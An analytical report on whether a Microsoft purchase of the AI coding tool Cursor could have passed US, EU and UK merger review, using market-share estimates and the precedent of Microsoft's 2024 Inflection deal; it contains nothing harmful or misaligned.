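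Microsoft had been working on Copilot for some time, but Cursor had still overtaken it in revenue. Owning Copilot therefore reduced Microsoft's need for Cursor only if Copilot could catch up on its own.

Anthropic and OpenAI might also have treated Cursor differently once Microsoft owned it, though this too is an inference. Anthropic, for example, might have been less willing to share unreleased models with a Microsoft subsidiary than with an independent startup. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI reportedly withdrew its models.

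SpaceX is a poor guide to what would have happened under Microsoft, because SpaceX owned xAI, whose models compete directly with OpenAI's, whereas Microsoft was one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and held a licence to its models until 2032. Anthropic already supplied Claude to Copilot and continued after launching Claude Code. Both suppliers would probably have kept selling to Cursor. The greater risk for Microsoft was that Cursor would lose early access and favourable prices, which would have made it a weaker product even if it still offered the same models.

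### What Cursor needed

Cursor wanted more computing power to train its models. In its announcement of the SpaceX partnership, Cursor wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute". It had increased the reinforcement learning behind Composer 1.5 more than twentyfold, then added further pre-training for Composer 2, and it said each increase in computing power had brought a clear improvement. According to The Next Web, Cursor was already renting tens of thousands of xAI's chips by then, which supports this account, although a company announcing a computing deal would naturally emphasise its need for one.

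Cursor's reliance on rivals made the compute shortage more urgent. It had no model to match the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, as TechCrunch's *SpaceX is working with Cursor and has an option to buy* pointed out, and it could stop depending on them only by training better models of its own. The kwokchain post estimated that this would cost billions, "if you can even get the compute".

The planned $2 billion funding round would have helped Cursor pay for computing capacity. Under a contract described in SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity that included about 325,000 Nvidia AI chips, or roughly $3,850 per chip per month. At that rate, which is only a rough guide, $2 billion would have rented 50,000 chips for about ten months. Cursor could have paid for longer out of the $2.7 billion it already had, but it also had losses to cover. A contract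 on Anthropic's scale would have used up the round in under two months.

Cursor abandoned its funding round after making its deal with SpaceX, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SiliconANGLE. SpaceX offered money and a large supply of chips, and promised to pay a substantial sum even if it did not buy Cursor. The investors in the round could offer only money and contacts, although Nvidia's contacts could have helped Cursor buy chips.

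Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had already turned down OpenAI. Two people told CNBC that OpenAI approached Anysphere in 2024 and again in early 2025, and one of them said the second round of talks also failed to gain traction. OpenAI then held talks to buy a rival, Windsurf, for about $3 billion. Fortune (2025) cited a TechCrunch report that Anysphere was not interested in being bought "even by OpenAI". At the time, Anysphere's revenue was growing rapidly and Claude Code was new.

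By April 2026 Cursor was prepared to give another firm the right to buy it. Either the price had become high enough or its leaders had grown less confident that they could compete alone. They may also have objected more to selling to a model supplier than to a company with spare chips. Under any of these explanations, Cursor might have considered an offer from Microsoft, so OpenAI's experience doesn't show that Cursor would have refused one.

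### Could Microsoft have supplied it?

Microsoft had the money to buy Cursor, but supplying it with computing power would have been harder. In April Microsoft's managers said that demand exceeded capacity and would keep doing so through 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. OpenAI had also committed the previous October to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft would have had to take any chips for Cursor from paying customers, Copilot or its own model teams.

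At the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, renting 50,000 chips would cost about $2.3 billion a year, little more than 1% of Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026. If Microsoft had bought Cursor for $50 billion, it could surely have afforded that too. But it would have had more trouble matching the scale of SpaceX's offer of Colossus, a computing centre designed to reach the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips. A few weeks later, SpaceX had enough capacity to rent hundreds of thousands of chips to Anthropic, while Microsoft's GitHub was turning away new Copilot customers. GitHub did this because of high costs as well as limited capacity, but the contrast suggests that SpaceX could have delivered large numbers of chips sooner than Microsoft.

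Unlike SpaceX, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to the code for fine-tuning them. Its October agreement with OpenAI preserved these rights. Cursor's researchers might therefore have been able to build the next Composer on one of OpenAI's models instead of a Chinese one. The published terms leave open whether Microsoft could have shared the weights with a new subsidiary for this purpose, and OpenAI would have had good reason to object, since the result would have competed with Codex. Even with OpenAI's consent, Cursor would have had to buy access to Claude from Anthropic, because many of its users wanted it.

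## Could a Microsoft purchase of Cursor have passed merger review?

Reuters reported a fear inside Microsoft that a purchase of Cursor "would not pass regulatory scrutiny". In the United States, regulators who want to stop a merger have to sue, and a judge decides whether the deal would break the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department both review mergers. They usually divide the work by industry, but according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, which one handles digital platforms is less clear, so either might have taken this case.

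### Filing, waiting and going to court

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Because of the word "may," the Justice Department has to show a reasonable probability of future harm, which is more than a possibility but less than a certainty.

Microsoft and Cursor would each have had to file the advance notice that the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires for large deals. In 2026 this requirement covered nearly every purchase above $535.5 million, whatever the size of the companies, and the filing fee for a deal this large was $2.46 million. The filing must include documents written for officers or directors that analyse the deal's effect on competition, so regulators would have received any slide prepared for Microsoft's executives that compared Copilot's market share with Cursor's.

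The filing starts a 30-day waiting period. If regulators take no action in that time, the companies may close the deal. The companies can withdraw the filing once and resubmit it, which gives regulators another 30 days and may avert a longer investigation. Regulators who still have serious concerns issue a second request, which is a demand for documents and data. The companies typically take several months to answer it and hand over millions of pages. They then cannot close the deal until 30 days after both have complied.

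Six months from announcement to clearance is very fast for a complicated deal that receives a second request, according to WilmerHale's *The FTC’s Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater* (2026). Many similar reviews have taken nine to 12 months or longer. At that pace, a review of a deal announced in mid-April 2026 would have ended between mid-January and mid-April 2027, or later.

The Justice Department would have asked a federal court for an injunction to block the deal. The FTC traditionally paired such a request with a case before its in-house judge. In February 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he preferred to seek a permanent injunction in federal court, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported that by September the agency was challenging mergers only in federal court.

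Even if both agencies had left the deal alone, state attorneys general could have sued under the same law. In 2026 a group of them challenged Paramount Skydance's planned $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and later settled, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*. The federal agencies can also challenge a deal years after it closes, as the FTC did with Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

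### When regulators presume harm

Microsoft's Copilot competed with Cursor, which in merger review is called a horizontal overlap. Regulators begin by measuring how concentrated the market is and how much the merger would increase that concentration. They use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with 100 equal firms scores 100.

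If two firms with 30% and 20% of a market merge, their contribution to the HHI rises from 1,300 points (30² + 20²) to 2,500 (50²). The increase of 1,200 is twice the product of their shares (2 × 30 × 20). Other firms' shares affect the level of the HHI but not the increase.

Under the agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, a merger is presumptively illegal in either of two situations:

- The HHI ends up above 1,800 after a rise of more than 100.
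- The merged firm has more than 30% of the market, again after a rise of more than 100.

The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at an HHI of 2,500 with a rise of more than 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The lower threshold covers many more deals. In a market of seven equal firms, for example, a merger of two raises the HHI from about 1,430 to 1,840, so the presumption applies even though six competitors remain.

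President Trump's appointees kept the Biden administration's 2023 merger guidelines. Ferguson announced in February 2025 that they would remain the FTC's framework for merger review. In January 2026, three months before Microsoft dropped Cursor, FTC lawyer Michael Franchak said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI deals in a volatile field (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). Chambers still described them as current in July.

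Guidelines do not bind judges, however, and companies can rebut the presumption with evidence that the market shares are misleading. A judge might also give the 30% threshold less weight if the HHI rose by only 150 points, because the Supreme Court case that the agencies cite for it involved a rise of roughly 600.

### Which products belong in the market?

Market shares depend on which products regulators count. A market includes the products that customers regard as close substitutes. In one common test, regulators consider whether a single owner of all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise their prices by about 5%. If so many customers would switch to other products that the increase would be unprofitable, regulators add those products to the market.

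Regulators could have proposed a narrow market of AI code editors, in which a person edits code with a model's help. This market would have included Cursor, VS Code with Copilot, Google's Antigravity and JetBrains' editors, but not Claude Code or Codex. Microsoft would have argued for a broad market of all coding agents. An even narrower market, limited to editors designed around AI from the start, would also have helped Microsoft, because it would have excluded Copilot, which is an add-on. But Cursor and Copilot did much the same work in closely related editors, so regulators would very likely have rejected a claim that they did not compete.

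The broad market fits spring 2026 better. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* (2026) puts coding assistants, AI editors, command-line agents and agent platforms in one category. Customers such as Valon had moved from Cursor to Claude Code, and Cursor made its "War Time" slides in response to Anthropic's newest model. Those slides would have helped Microsoft, because courts consider which companies a business sees as its competitors.

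Microsoft's own documents could have helped either side. Jay Parikh, who oversees the division that includes GitHub, privately warned his deputies that rivals such as Cursor and Claude Code could displace Copilot and GitHub's code hosting, according to a report by The Information quoted by Parekh in *AI*. Because he named Claude Code alongside Cursor, Microsoft could have cited the warning to support the broad market definition. But he also described Cursor as a serious threat to Microsoft, and section 7 is meant to prevent a company from removing such a threat by buying it.

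Two recent American decisions favoured broad market definitions. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking, because he counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors. The FTC has appealed. In February 2026 the Justice Department cleared the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock photo platforms, without conditions. Goodwin attributes that decision partly to growing competition from AI image generators. The Getty case closely resembles a Cursor purchase, since Microsoft and Cursor were also leading rivals and could have cited a new kind of AI product that was taking their customers.

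### What the available shares show

No public source gives reliable revenue shares for coding tools. The best substitute is a pair of surveys by JetBrains, which sells its own coding tools but polls more than 10,000 developers at a time. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 29% of developers used Copilot at work, while Cursor and Claude Code were each used by 18%. JetBrains' own assistants were used by 11%, Antigravity by 6% and Codex by 3%.

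Many developers use several tools, so these percentages are not market shares. Dividing each by their total, 85, gives Copilot roughly 34.1% of all reported use and Cursor 21.2%. Their merger would have raised the HHI by 2 × 34.1 × 21.2, or about 1,450 points. Including the general chatbots that developers also used for coding, chiefly ChatGPT at 28%, lowers the increase to about 650.

Developers' use of these tools changed within half a year. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that between May and July 39% of developers used Claude Code, 21% Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. JetBrains' tools followed at 9%, the open-source agent OpenCode at 7% and Antigravity at 6%.

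The table uses the same method for both surveys and adds two other measures. All figures are estimates, and HHI values are rounded to the nearest 50 points. The shares for AI code editors are illustrative, because they come from simply removing Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from the survey results.

| Market and measure | Combined share | Rise in HHI | HHI after the deal | Does the presumption apply? |
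|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI code editors, use in January 2026 (illustrative) | 73% | 2,550 | 5,800 | Yes |
| All coding agents and assistants, use in January 2026 | 55% | 1,450 | 3,750 | Yes |
| The same plus chatbots, use in January 2026 | 37% | 650 | 2,500 | Yes |
| AI code editors, use in May–July 2026 (illustrative) | 69% | 2,200 | 5,250 | Yes |
| All coding agents and assistants, use in May–July 2026 | 30% | 400 | 2,500 | Yes |
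| All coding agents, revenue in spring 2026 | 31–35% | 300–400 | Unknown | Depends on which customers count |
| All coding agents, signed work in public GitHub projects, June 2026 | 11% | 50 | 6,100 | No |

The revenue row compares Cursor's $2.7 billion for March and a rough estimate of $700 million for Copilot in January with Gartner's April figure for the whole market, $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion. But Gartner's figure covers enterprise coding agents, and about 40% of Cursor's revenue came from individuals. If only business customers are counted, the two companies' combined share falls to at most 24%, below the 30% threshold.

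The last row comes from Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), which counts code changes that agents have visibly signed in public GitHub projects. Of 136.1 million changes, Claude Code accounted for 104.9 million, Cursor for 10.7 million and Copilot for 4.1 million. These figures are poor evidence of market share, though they would have helped Microsoft's case. They exclude private projects, where companies do most of their paid work, and a line that Copilot suggests and a developer accepts normally carries no signature. The index also counts different units for different agents, as Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* acknowledges.

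The JetBrains survey also gives no results for many smaller tools. This hardly matters for January, when the missing tools would have needed almost as much use as the six listed ones combined for the merger to avoid both thresholds. By summer, missing use equal to about a fifth of the listed total would have been enough if it was spread over many small tools.

Microsoft would have known the January figures, or something like them, when it considered buying Cursor. In those figures, Microsoft's coding tool was the most popular and Cursor was tied for second with one other. Anyone at Microsoft who ran this calculation in March would have concluded that regulators would presume the deal illegal.

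Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI makes the concentration figures worse. When a customer leaves Copilot for Codex, Microsoft recovers a little of the loss through its stake, so it has slightly less reason to compete for that customer. Regulators examine minority interests of this kind. In the extreme case, if they had treated Codex as Microsoft's own product, the summer figures would have shown a combined share of 45% and a rise of about 750. Microsoft does not control OpenAI, so the true effect would be much smaller.

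### What Microsoft could have done to other tools

Regulators would also have examined whether the merged firm could deny rivals an input or sales channel they need, or offer it on worse terms. The 2023 guidelines set no formal market share threshold for these vertical concerns. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines With Significant Changes*, the agencies infer that a firm has or is approaching monopoly power over a product once its share reaches 50%, but a smaller share can still cause concern if the product is important enough to rivals.

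Visual Studio Code raises the most serious vertical concern, because Microsoft had already cut off its C and C++ extension in other companies' versions of the editor. Microsoft could do this without owning Cursor, but a purchase would have given it more to gain. If it made a rival editor worse, some of that editor's users would switch to Cursor rather than Copilot, and Microsoft would earn nothing from them unless it owned Cursor. Open VSX, the alternative extension registry, might also have suffered if Cursor had switched from it to Microsoft's store.

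GitHub stores the code that coding agents work on. Microsoft could have given Cursor better access to it than Claude Code or Codex, for instance by letting Cursor see new features first. Slowing rivals down would have been riskier, since customers who liked those agents might have moved their code elsewhere. Another objection, suggested by Parikh's warning, is that Cursor might one day have replaced GitHub as the place where developers keep their code. If so, a purchase would have removed a potential competitor in code hosting, where Microsoft was stronger than in coding agents. Cursor's purchase of Graphite, a code review service, gives this theory some support, but code review is only part of what GitHub does.

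OpenAI's models were a smaller concern, because Microsoft's exclusive rights to them ended on 27 April. Before then, a regulator could have asked whether Microsoft would raise prices for competing editors that bought access through Azure. In a review that began in April, regulators would have spent nearly all their time examining the new, non-exclusive arrangement.

Azure gave Microsoft little power over rival coding tools, because their makers could rent computing capacity from Amazon, Google or, as Anthropic did, SpaceX. A chip shortage would have made it harder for them to switch suppliers quickly, but Microsoft was short of chips too.

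Cursor also knew things about its suppliers that they might not have wanted Microsoft to learn. Anthropic had given it early access to unreleased models, and Cursor could see how each company's models performed with real customers. Ferguson raised a similar concern in July 2026 about IonQ, a quantum computer maker that was buying a chip manufacturer used by its competitors. He believed IonQ would gain access to those competitors' confidential information. The FTC's only other commissioner, Mark Meador, found the evidence of harm insufficient, partly because IonQ would control far less than half of the relevant manufacturing market. The FTC let the deal through because it cannot sue on a tied vote.

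### How quickly competitors arrived

Microsoft's best defence would have been how quickly new products gained users. About 3% of developers used Claude Code in spring 2025, and by summer 2026 it was the most widely used tool. Codex grew fivefold in about half a year, and Google had launched Antigravity only two months before the January survey. If Microsoft had raised Copilot's and Cursor's prices after a merger, developers would have had several good alternatives, at least two of which were growing much faster than Copilot.

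Claude Code was even stronger among American developers, who would have mattered most to an American court. In January, 24% of developers in the United States and Canada used it, and by summer 47% of developers in the United States did.

Switching also looked easy, since the developers Garfinkle interviewed already combined several tools. JetBrains concluded that product quality now mattered more than ecosystem lock-in. It has an interest in saying so, because it sells editors that work with other companies' agents, but the shift in its survey figures supports the conclusion.

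A regulator could have answered this defence. Companies with more than 5,000 employees change tools more slowly because their security departments must approve each one, and 40% of developers in such companies used Copilot in January. Regulators can define a market around a distinct group of customers, and these companies would have been an obvious choice. There is no published figure for Cursor's share of that market, so the effect of the merger is hard to estimate. But Cursor had been adding the controls these customers wanted, and a purchase would have ended its attempt to win them from Copilot.

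Among the new competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train leading models and can spend billions on a coding agent, so their success is weak evidence about a new startup's prospects. OpenCode is a partial exception because it reached 7% of developers without a large company behind it, but it is an open-source project and does not show that a business could do the same.

Microsoft might also have argued that the merger would benefit customers, for example by giving Cursor more computing power and making Copilot cheaper to run. American courts have not routinely accepted such arguments. A company has to prove that the benefits are real, large enough to outweigh the harm, and impossible to achieve without the merger. Microsoft would probably have failed to prove the last point, because Cursor could rent computing power, as it was already doing from xAI.

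### Could Microsoft have offered concessions?

American regulators were more willing to settle merger cases in 2026 than they had been under President Biden. Boeing, for example, settled a case over its purchase of the aircraft parts maker Spirit AeroSystems by selling part of the business and promising to keep supplying Boeing's competitors. According to Goodwin, Meador said in March that remedies were essential to merger enforcement.

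When merging companies compete directly, the agencies generally want them to sell a complete business that can compete by itself. Microsoft would have had to sell Copilot, since selling Cursor would have defeated the purpose of the deal. The buyer would have needed Copilot's customers, engineers and brand, long-term access to GitHub and VS Code, and a supply of models. The buyer would still have depended on Microsoft, which would have owned Copilot's closest competitor, Cursor. Microsoft would also have given up Copilot's 4.7 million paying subscribers.

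Selling only part of Copilot, such as its business for individual developers, would have hurt Microsoft less but been harder to justify to regulators. Individuals and companies used much of the same software, and a buyer with only the individual customers would have been a weak replacement for Cursor as a competitor.

Promises about future conduct would have worked better for the vertical concerns. Microsoft could have agreed to offer its extensions to competing editors for some years, give all agents equal access to GitHub, and keep other companies' model data away from its own developers. Ferguson wrote in the IonQ case that he was sceptical of such promises but would not rule them out, partly because the government had lost several vertical merger cases after companies offered them unprompted.

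None of these promises would have preserved competition between Copilot and Cursor. Microsoft could have kept the two products separate and frozen their prices, but a regulator would have had to supervise the arrangement in a field where products and pricing changed every few months. Microsoft therefore could not easily have negotiated away the overlap. To keep both products, it would have had to convince regulators or a judge that other companies provided enough competition.

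### The EU and the UK

The European Commission reviews mergers when the companies' sales exceed certain thresholds. Under the main test, at least two of the companies must each have had EU sales of more than €250 million. Microsoft easily met this threshold, but Cursor probably did not. Its total sales for the financial year that ended in January 2026 were well under $1 billion, since its annualised revenue passed that mark only in November. To meet the test, Cursor would have needed more than a quarter of those sales to come from the EU. It might have met an alternative test, which lowers the threshold to €100 million but also requires sales in at least three member states.

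European regulators could have reviewed the deal even if it met neither test. Germany and Austria can review a merger based on its price if the target has significant business there, and $50 billion is far above their thresholds. Some other countries, including Italy, can call in smaller deals that raise competition concerns. National authorities with jurisdiction can then ask the Commission to take over the review. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of the startup Run:ai. Nvidia is challenging this route in court, and the judges heard the case in March 2026.

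On 30 April the Commission published draft guidelines with an "innovation shield", under which purchases of startups would in principle raise no concerns. Microsoft could not have used the shield, which excludes companies designated as gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Microsoft is a gatekeeper because of Windows and LinkedIn. The draft also treats strengthening a dominant position as a harm in its own right, which would have supported an objection based on GitHub.

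The UK's CMA could have claimed jurisdiction more easily. It can review a deal if the target has UK sales above £100 million, or if the companies together supply at least 25% of some product in the UK and the merger increases that share. Since 2025 it can also review a deal if one company has a 33% share of any product and more than £350 million in UK sales, and the other has a connection to the UK. Microsoft met this last test through Windows alone. The CMA had also asserted jurisdiction over Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection in 2024, though that was not a conventional purchase.

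It is less certain whether the CMA would have used its power. It blocked no mergers in 2025, and in global markets it now tends to wait to see whether other authorities solve the problem. But it still has four months to change its mind, and it does not always agree with American regulators. In May 2026 it allowed Getty and Shutterstock to merge only if Shutterstock sold its editorial business, three months after the Justice Department had cleared the deal unconditionally.

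### Clearance, delay or prohibition

A quick clearance would have been very unlikely. The January market shares were so far above the thresholds in the American merger guidelines that regulators would have had to ignore those guidelines to let the initial 30-day review period expire. Goodwin describes early 2026 as a permissive time for technology mergers, but the Justice Department cleared the merger of Getty and Shutterstock only after an extended review. The large technology deals that passed easily, such as Palo Alto Networks' $25 billion purchase of the security company CyberArk, mostly combined complementary products.

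The purchase would most likely have been cleared, with or without conditions, after a long review. When Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard, 21 months passed between the announcement and the closing. Until closing, the companies would have had to run Copilot and Cursor separately or pay fines of up to $54,540 a day. Microsoft could have sold Cursor computing power, but it could not have merged the teams or directed Cursor's plans.

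A nine-month review would have been a long wait in this market. Between January and summer 2026, Cursor's share of developers fell by a third while its revenue kept rising, and Microsoft would have been committed to a price that reflected neither trend. Cursor could have lost staff and customers during the wait. It would probably have demanded a large reverse termination fee, which the buyer owes if the deal fails for stated reasons such as a regulator's refusal. SpaceX had much less overlap with Cursor and could offer a simpler path to approval. Fear of such a review can stop a deal before anyone files it. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) attributed this effect to the stricter approach of the Biden years.

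There was a real risk that the purchase would be blocked, but it probably would have been allowed, at least in the United States. The government would have started with a strong legal presumption against the deal and documents showing that Microsoft feared Cursor. By the time of a trial, probably in 2027, Microsoft could have shown that Claude Code had nearly twice as many users as Copilot and more than Copilot and Cursor combined. A judge who viewed markets as the judge in the Meta case did might well have allowed the deal. The people at Microsoft who expected a difficult review were almost certainly right, but the evidence does not support the view that regulators were sure to stop the purchase.

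## What happened when regulators examined Microsoft's 2024 Inflection deal?

In March 2024, two years before it dropped Cursor, Microsoft took over most of another AI startup, Inflection, without buying the company. It hired nearly all of the staff and licensed the technology. Authorities in the UK, the EU, Germany, the United States and Brazil looked into the deal, and their decisions suggest how they might have treated a similar arrangement with Cursor. The comparison is an inference. Reuters does not mention Inflection in its report on Cursor, and nobody is known to have cited the case as a reason for Microsoft's retreat. (Inception, the startup Microsoft was talking to in May 2026, is a different company.)

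The European side of the case is more relevant because of a report in The Information. As quoted by Parekh, it said that Microsoft executives considered buying Cursor in 2025 but "demurred over EU antitrust concerns", according to one person involved in the talks. A second newsroom therefore supports the antitrust explanation, and it points to Europe, which Reuters does not. But Reuters dates Microsoft's interest to spring 2026, so Microsoft may have looked at Cursor twice, or one of the accounts may have the date wrong.

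### What Microsoft took from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. The company trained its own language models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI, which runs the company's consumer chatbot, Copilot. This is a separate product from GitHub Copilot.

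The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the UK authority's full decision, sets out the parts of the deal:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and the vast majority accepted. Inflection had about 70 people.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to license the same technology to others.
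- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection.
- It agreed to lend some of the engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

The published decision leaves out the sums, but the Wall Street Journal put the payment at about $650 million, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*.

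Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection had not been an option. It said it already had a chatbot and did not want a second one, another brand, or the users of Inflection's chatbot, Pi. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this only "to an extent" and that some pointed to other motives, which the published text leaves out.

### Why the CMA called it a merger

Nobody had reported the deal to the CMA, whose own staff spotted it. UK law lets the CMA review a deal when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so a buyer can acquire one without buying shares.

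The UK Supreme Court has ruled that a firm does not acquire an enterprise if it picks up only "bare assets", such as equipment or workers it could have found separately on the open market. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft got more from Inflection than it could have got by hiring similar people one at a time, and whether the people it hired carried on something Inflection had been doing.

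Microsoft said no to both. Its main arguments were that:

- individual employees had chosen to resign and accept individual offers, none of which depended on how many colleagues also accepted;
- it had taken the licence only so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued;
- Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, and could do what it liked with them;
- the new employees were working on Copilot, so Inflection's business had not continued inside Microsoft.

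The CMA looked at the deal's economic result and gave its legal form little weight. Almost all of Inflection's team had moved to Microsoft, bringing its shared know-how. That mattered more in AI than in most industries, because a model or chatbot soon becomes obsolete unless skilled people keep developing it. A competitor recruiting on the open market would not have got a team with established projects and ways of working that could start on Microsoft's products at once. The team also continued its earlier work on consumer AI at Microsoft, though for a different product.

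The individual job offers did not change this. Microsoft made them after signing the agreement in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up their claims. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence. Its guidance had long allowed for this, but according to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not previously applied the idea to a deal of this type.

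The deal also had to be big enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's UK revenue was too small, so the CMA used its alternative test, which requires the companies to have a combined share of at least 25% of some product in the UK. It counted visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Inflection's Pi had less than 5%, but the companies' combined share was between 60% and 70%.

Nearly all of that came from ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because it thought Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in 2019. Microsoft's own chatbot had no more than 5% of visits, so without ChatGPT the deal would have fallen far short of 25% on this measure. In March 2025 the CMA (2025) decided that the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI did not itself qualify for a merger investigation. Both positions can be right if Microsoft gained its influence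 in 2019 and nothing since then amounted to a new merger.

Microsoft also argued that employees have no market share and that Pi had stayed with Inflection, but the CMA used Pi's share from just before the deal. This part of the reasoning matters most for Cursor because, if Microsoft had hired Cursor's team and left the editor behind, the CMA could have counted all of Cursor's users as if Microsoft had bought the company.

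### Why the CMA cleared it

Pi accounted for almost none of the combined share, which at more than 60% would normally suggest a serious problem. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the CMA's data, and its share of visits stayed flat between January and April 2024 while many competitors grew. The figures left out people who used chatbots through phone apps, so the CMA treated them as a rough guide and gave more weight to other evidence.

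Pi's selling point was its emotional intelligence. Competitors told the CMA that this put no real pressure on them, and the CMA found that these competitors could easily copy Pi's features if users came to value them. Inflection had also begun to offer its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers named a feature that made the models better than established alternatives. The CMA therefore found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition, and cleared it on 4 September 2024, seven weeks after opening its formal investigation.

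The Dutch competition authority, ACM, had a higher opinion of Pi than the CMA did. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, ACM said that Inflection's user base had grown substantially in a short time and that Microsoft might have eliminated an innovative newcomer. The CMA's conclusion carries more weight because the CMA had collected usage data, internal documents and statements from competitors, while ACM was explaining why it had wanted an investigation.

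### How the European Commission lost the case

The European Commission (2024) also considered the deal a merger. It wrote that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and that what remained of Inflection had moved into a different business. But Inflection's sales were too low for the deal to need approval from the Commission or any member state.

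The Commission tried to use Article 22 of the EU's merger rules, which lets member states ask it to examine a deal that falls below the EU thresholds. In July 2024 it invited them to do so, and seven did. On 3 September, the day before the CMA published its clearance, the EU's highest court ruled on another case that had also relied on Article 22.

In that case the Commission had blocked Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing equipment, from buying the biotech company GRAIL, although GRAIL had no revenue in Europe. According to Eubelius' *Illumina/GRAIL*, the court held that the Commission may not encourage or accept referrals from countries that lack the power to review a deal themselves. All seven countries withdrew their referral requests over Inflection, and the Commission dropped the matter on 18 September without deciding whether the deal harmed competition.

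Foo reported for Reuters that critics had called the Commission's use of Article 22 regulatory overreach, while the Commission saw it as a defence against large companies that buy startups to shut them down. The EU's General Court later confirmed in *Brasserie Nationale and Munhowen v Commission* that, even after the ruling, the Commission can in principle still accept referrals from Luxembourg, which has no merger review system of its own.

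Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then considered whether to take the case itself under its price-based test, which has a threshold of €400 million but also requires substantial business in Germany. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it said that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a takeover of Inflection, and that the price was high enough. But Pi had too few German users, so the authority closed the case in November 2024.

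That obstacle would be unlikely to have protected a deal with Cursor, which had more than a million daily users worldwide and many paying businesses. Its German figures are not public, but they were very likely large enough to count. Germany could then probably have referred the case to the Commission, which may explain how Microsoft could have worried about the EU in 2025.

According to the law firm Noerr, the German authority's president, Andreas Mundt, proposed extending its jurisdiction further by lowering the value threshold to €300 million and considering a target's future business in Germany. Counting future business might have allowed the authority to review the Inflection deal.

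### The unfinished American inquiry

In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC had ordered Microsoft and Inflection to hand over documents going back two years. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2024), the agency wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection while avoiding a merger review. At the time, companies had to report acquisitions worth $119.5 million or more to regulators, less than a fifth of what Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection.

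Whether Microsoft had to report the deal did not depend only on the size of the payment, because the American notification rules apply to purchases of shares or assets. Hiring someone is normally neither, and a non-exclusive licence is not usually an asset purchase, because the seller can still use and license the technology. The FTC would have had to show that the parts of the deal added up to a purchase, much as the CMA did under a broader British law. Microsoft told GeekWire it was "confident" that it had met its reporting obligations.

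The FTC has not announced a result and is not known to have fined Microsoft or challenged the deal. It also looked into whether Microsoft had structured its OpenAI investment as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2025). The agency's wider inquiry into Microsoft was still active in February 2026, but it is not publicly known whether it covers Inflection.

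Recent changes to American filing rules have not closed this gap. Goodwin describes the federal paperwork in the first half of 2026 as materially lighter than before. Colorado and Washington now require their own filings for certain deals, but these accompany federal filings, so a hire-and-license deal that needs no federal filing would probably not need a state one either.

### Brazil reopens the question

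Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened an inquiry into the Inflection deal in August 2024 after reading what the British regulator had published, according to Digital Policy Alert. It decided the case on 13 May 2026, the same day Reuters published its report on Cursor. The deal did not meet Brazil's revenue thresholds, but the law lets CADE call in smaller deals. Its members voted unanimously to give Microsoft and Inflection 30 days to notify theirs, according to CADE's *Ata da 265ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026).

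The commissioner in charge, José Levi, reasoned that an AI startup's main assets are often its technology and its skilled people, so a deal that transfers both follows, in CADE's summary of his view, "the economic logic of conventional acquisitions". In July, more than two years after Suleyman's team joined Microsoft, CADE cleared the deal without restrictions, according to Baumert (2026), in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*. CADE called the arrangement a "reverse acqui-hire", a new form of asset purchase.

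| Authority | Did it consider the deal a merger? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK (CMA) | Yes | Cleared in September 2024 |
| European Commission | Yes | Dropped in September 2024 for lack of jurisdiction |
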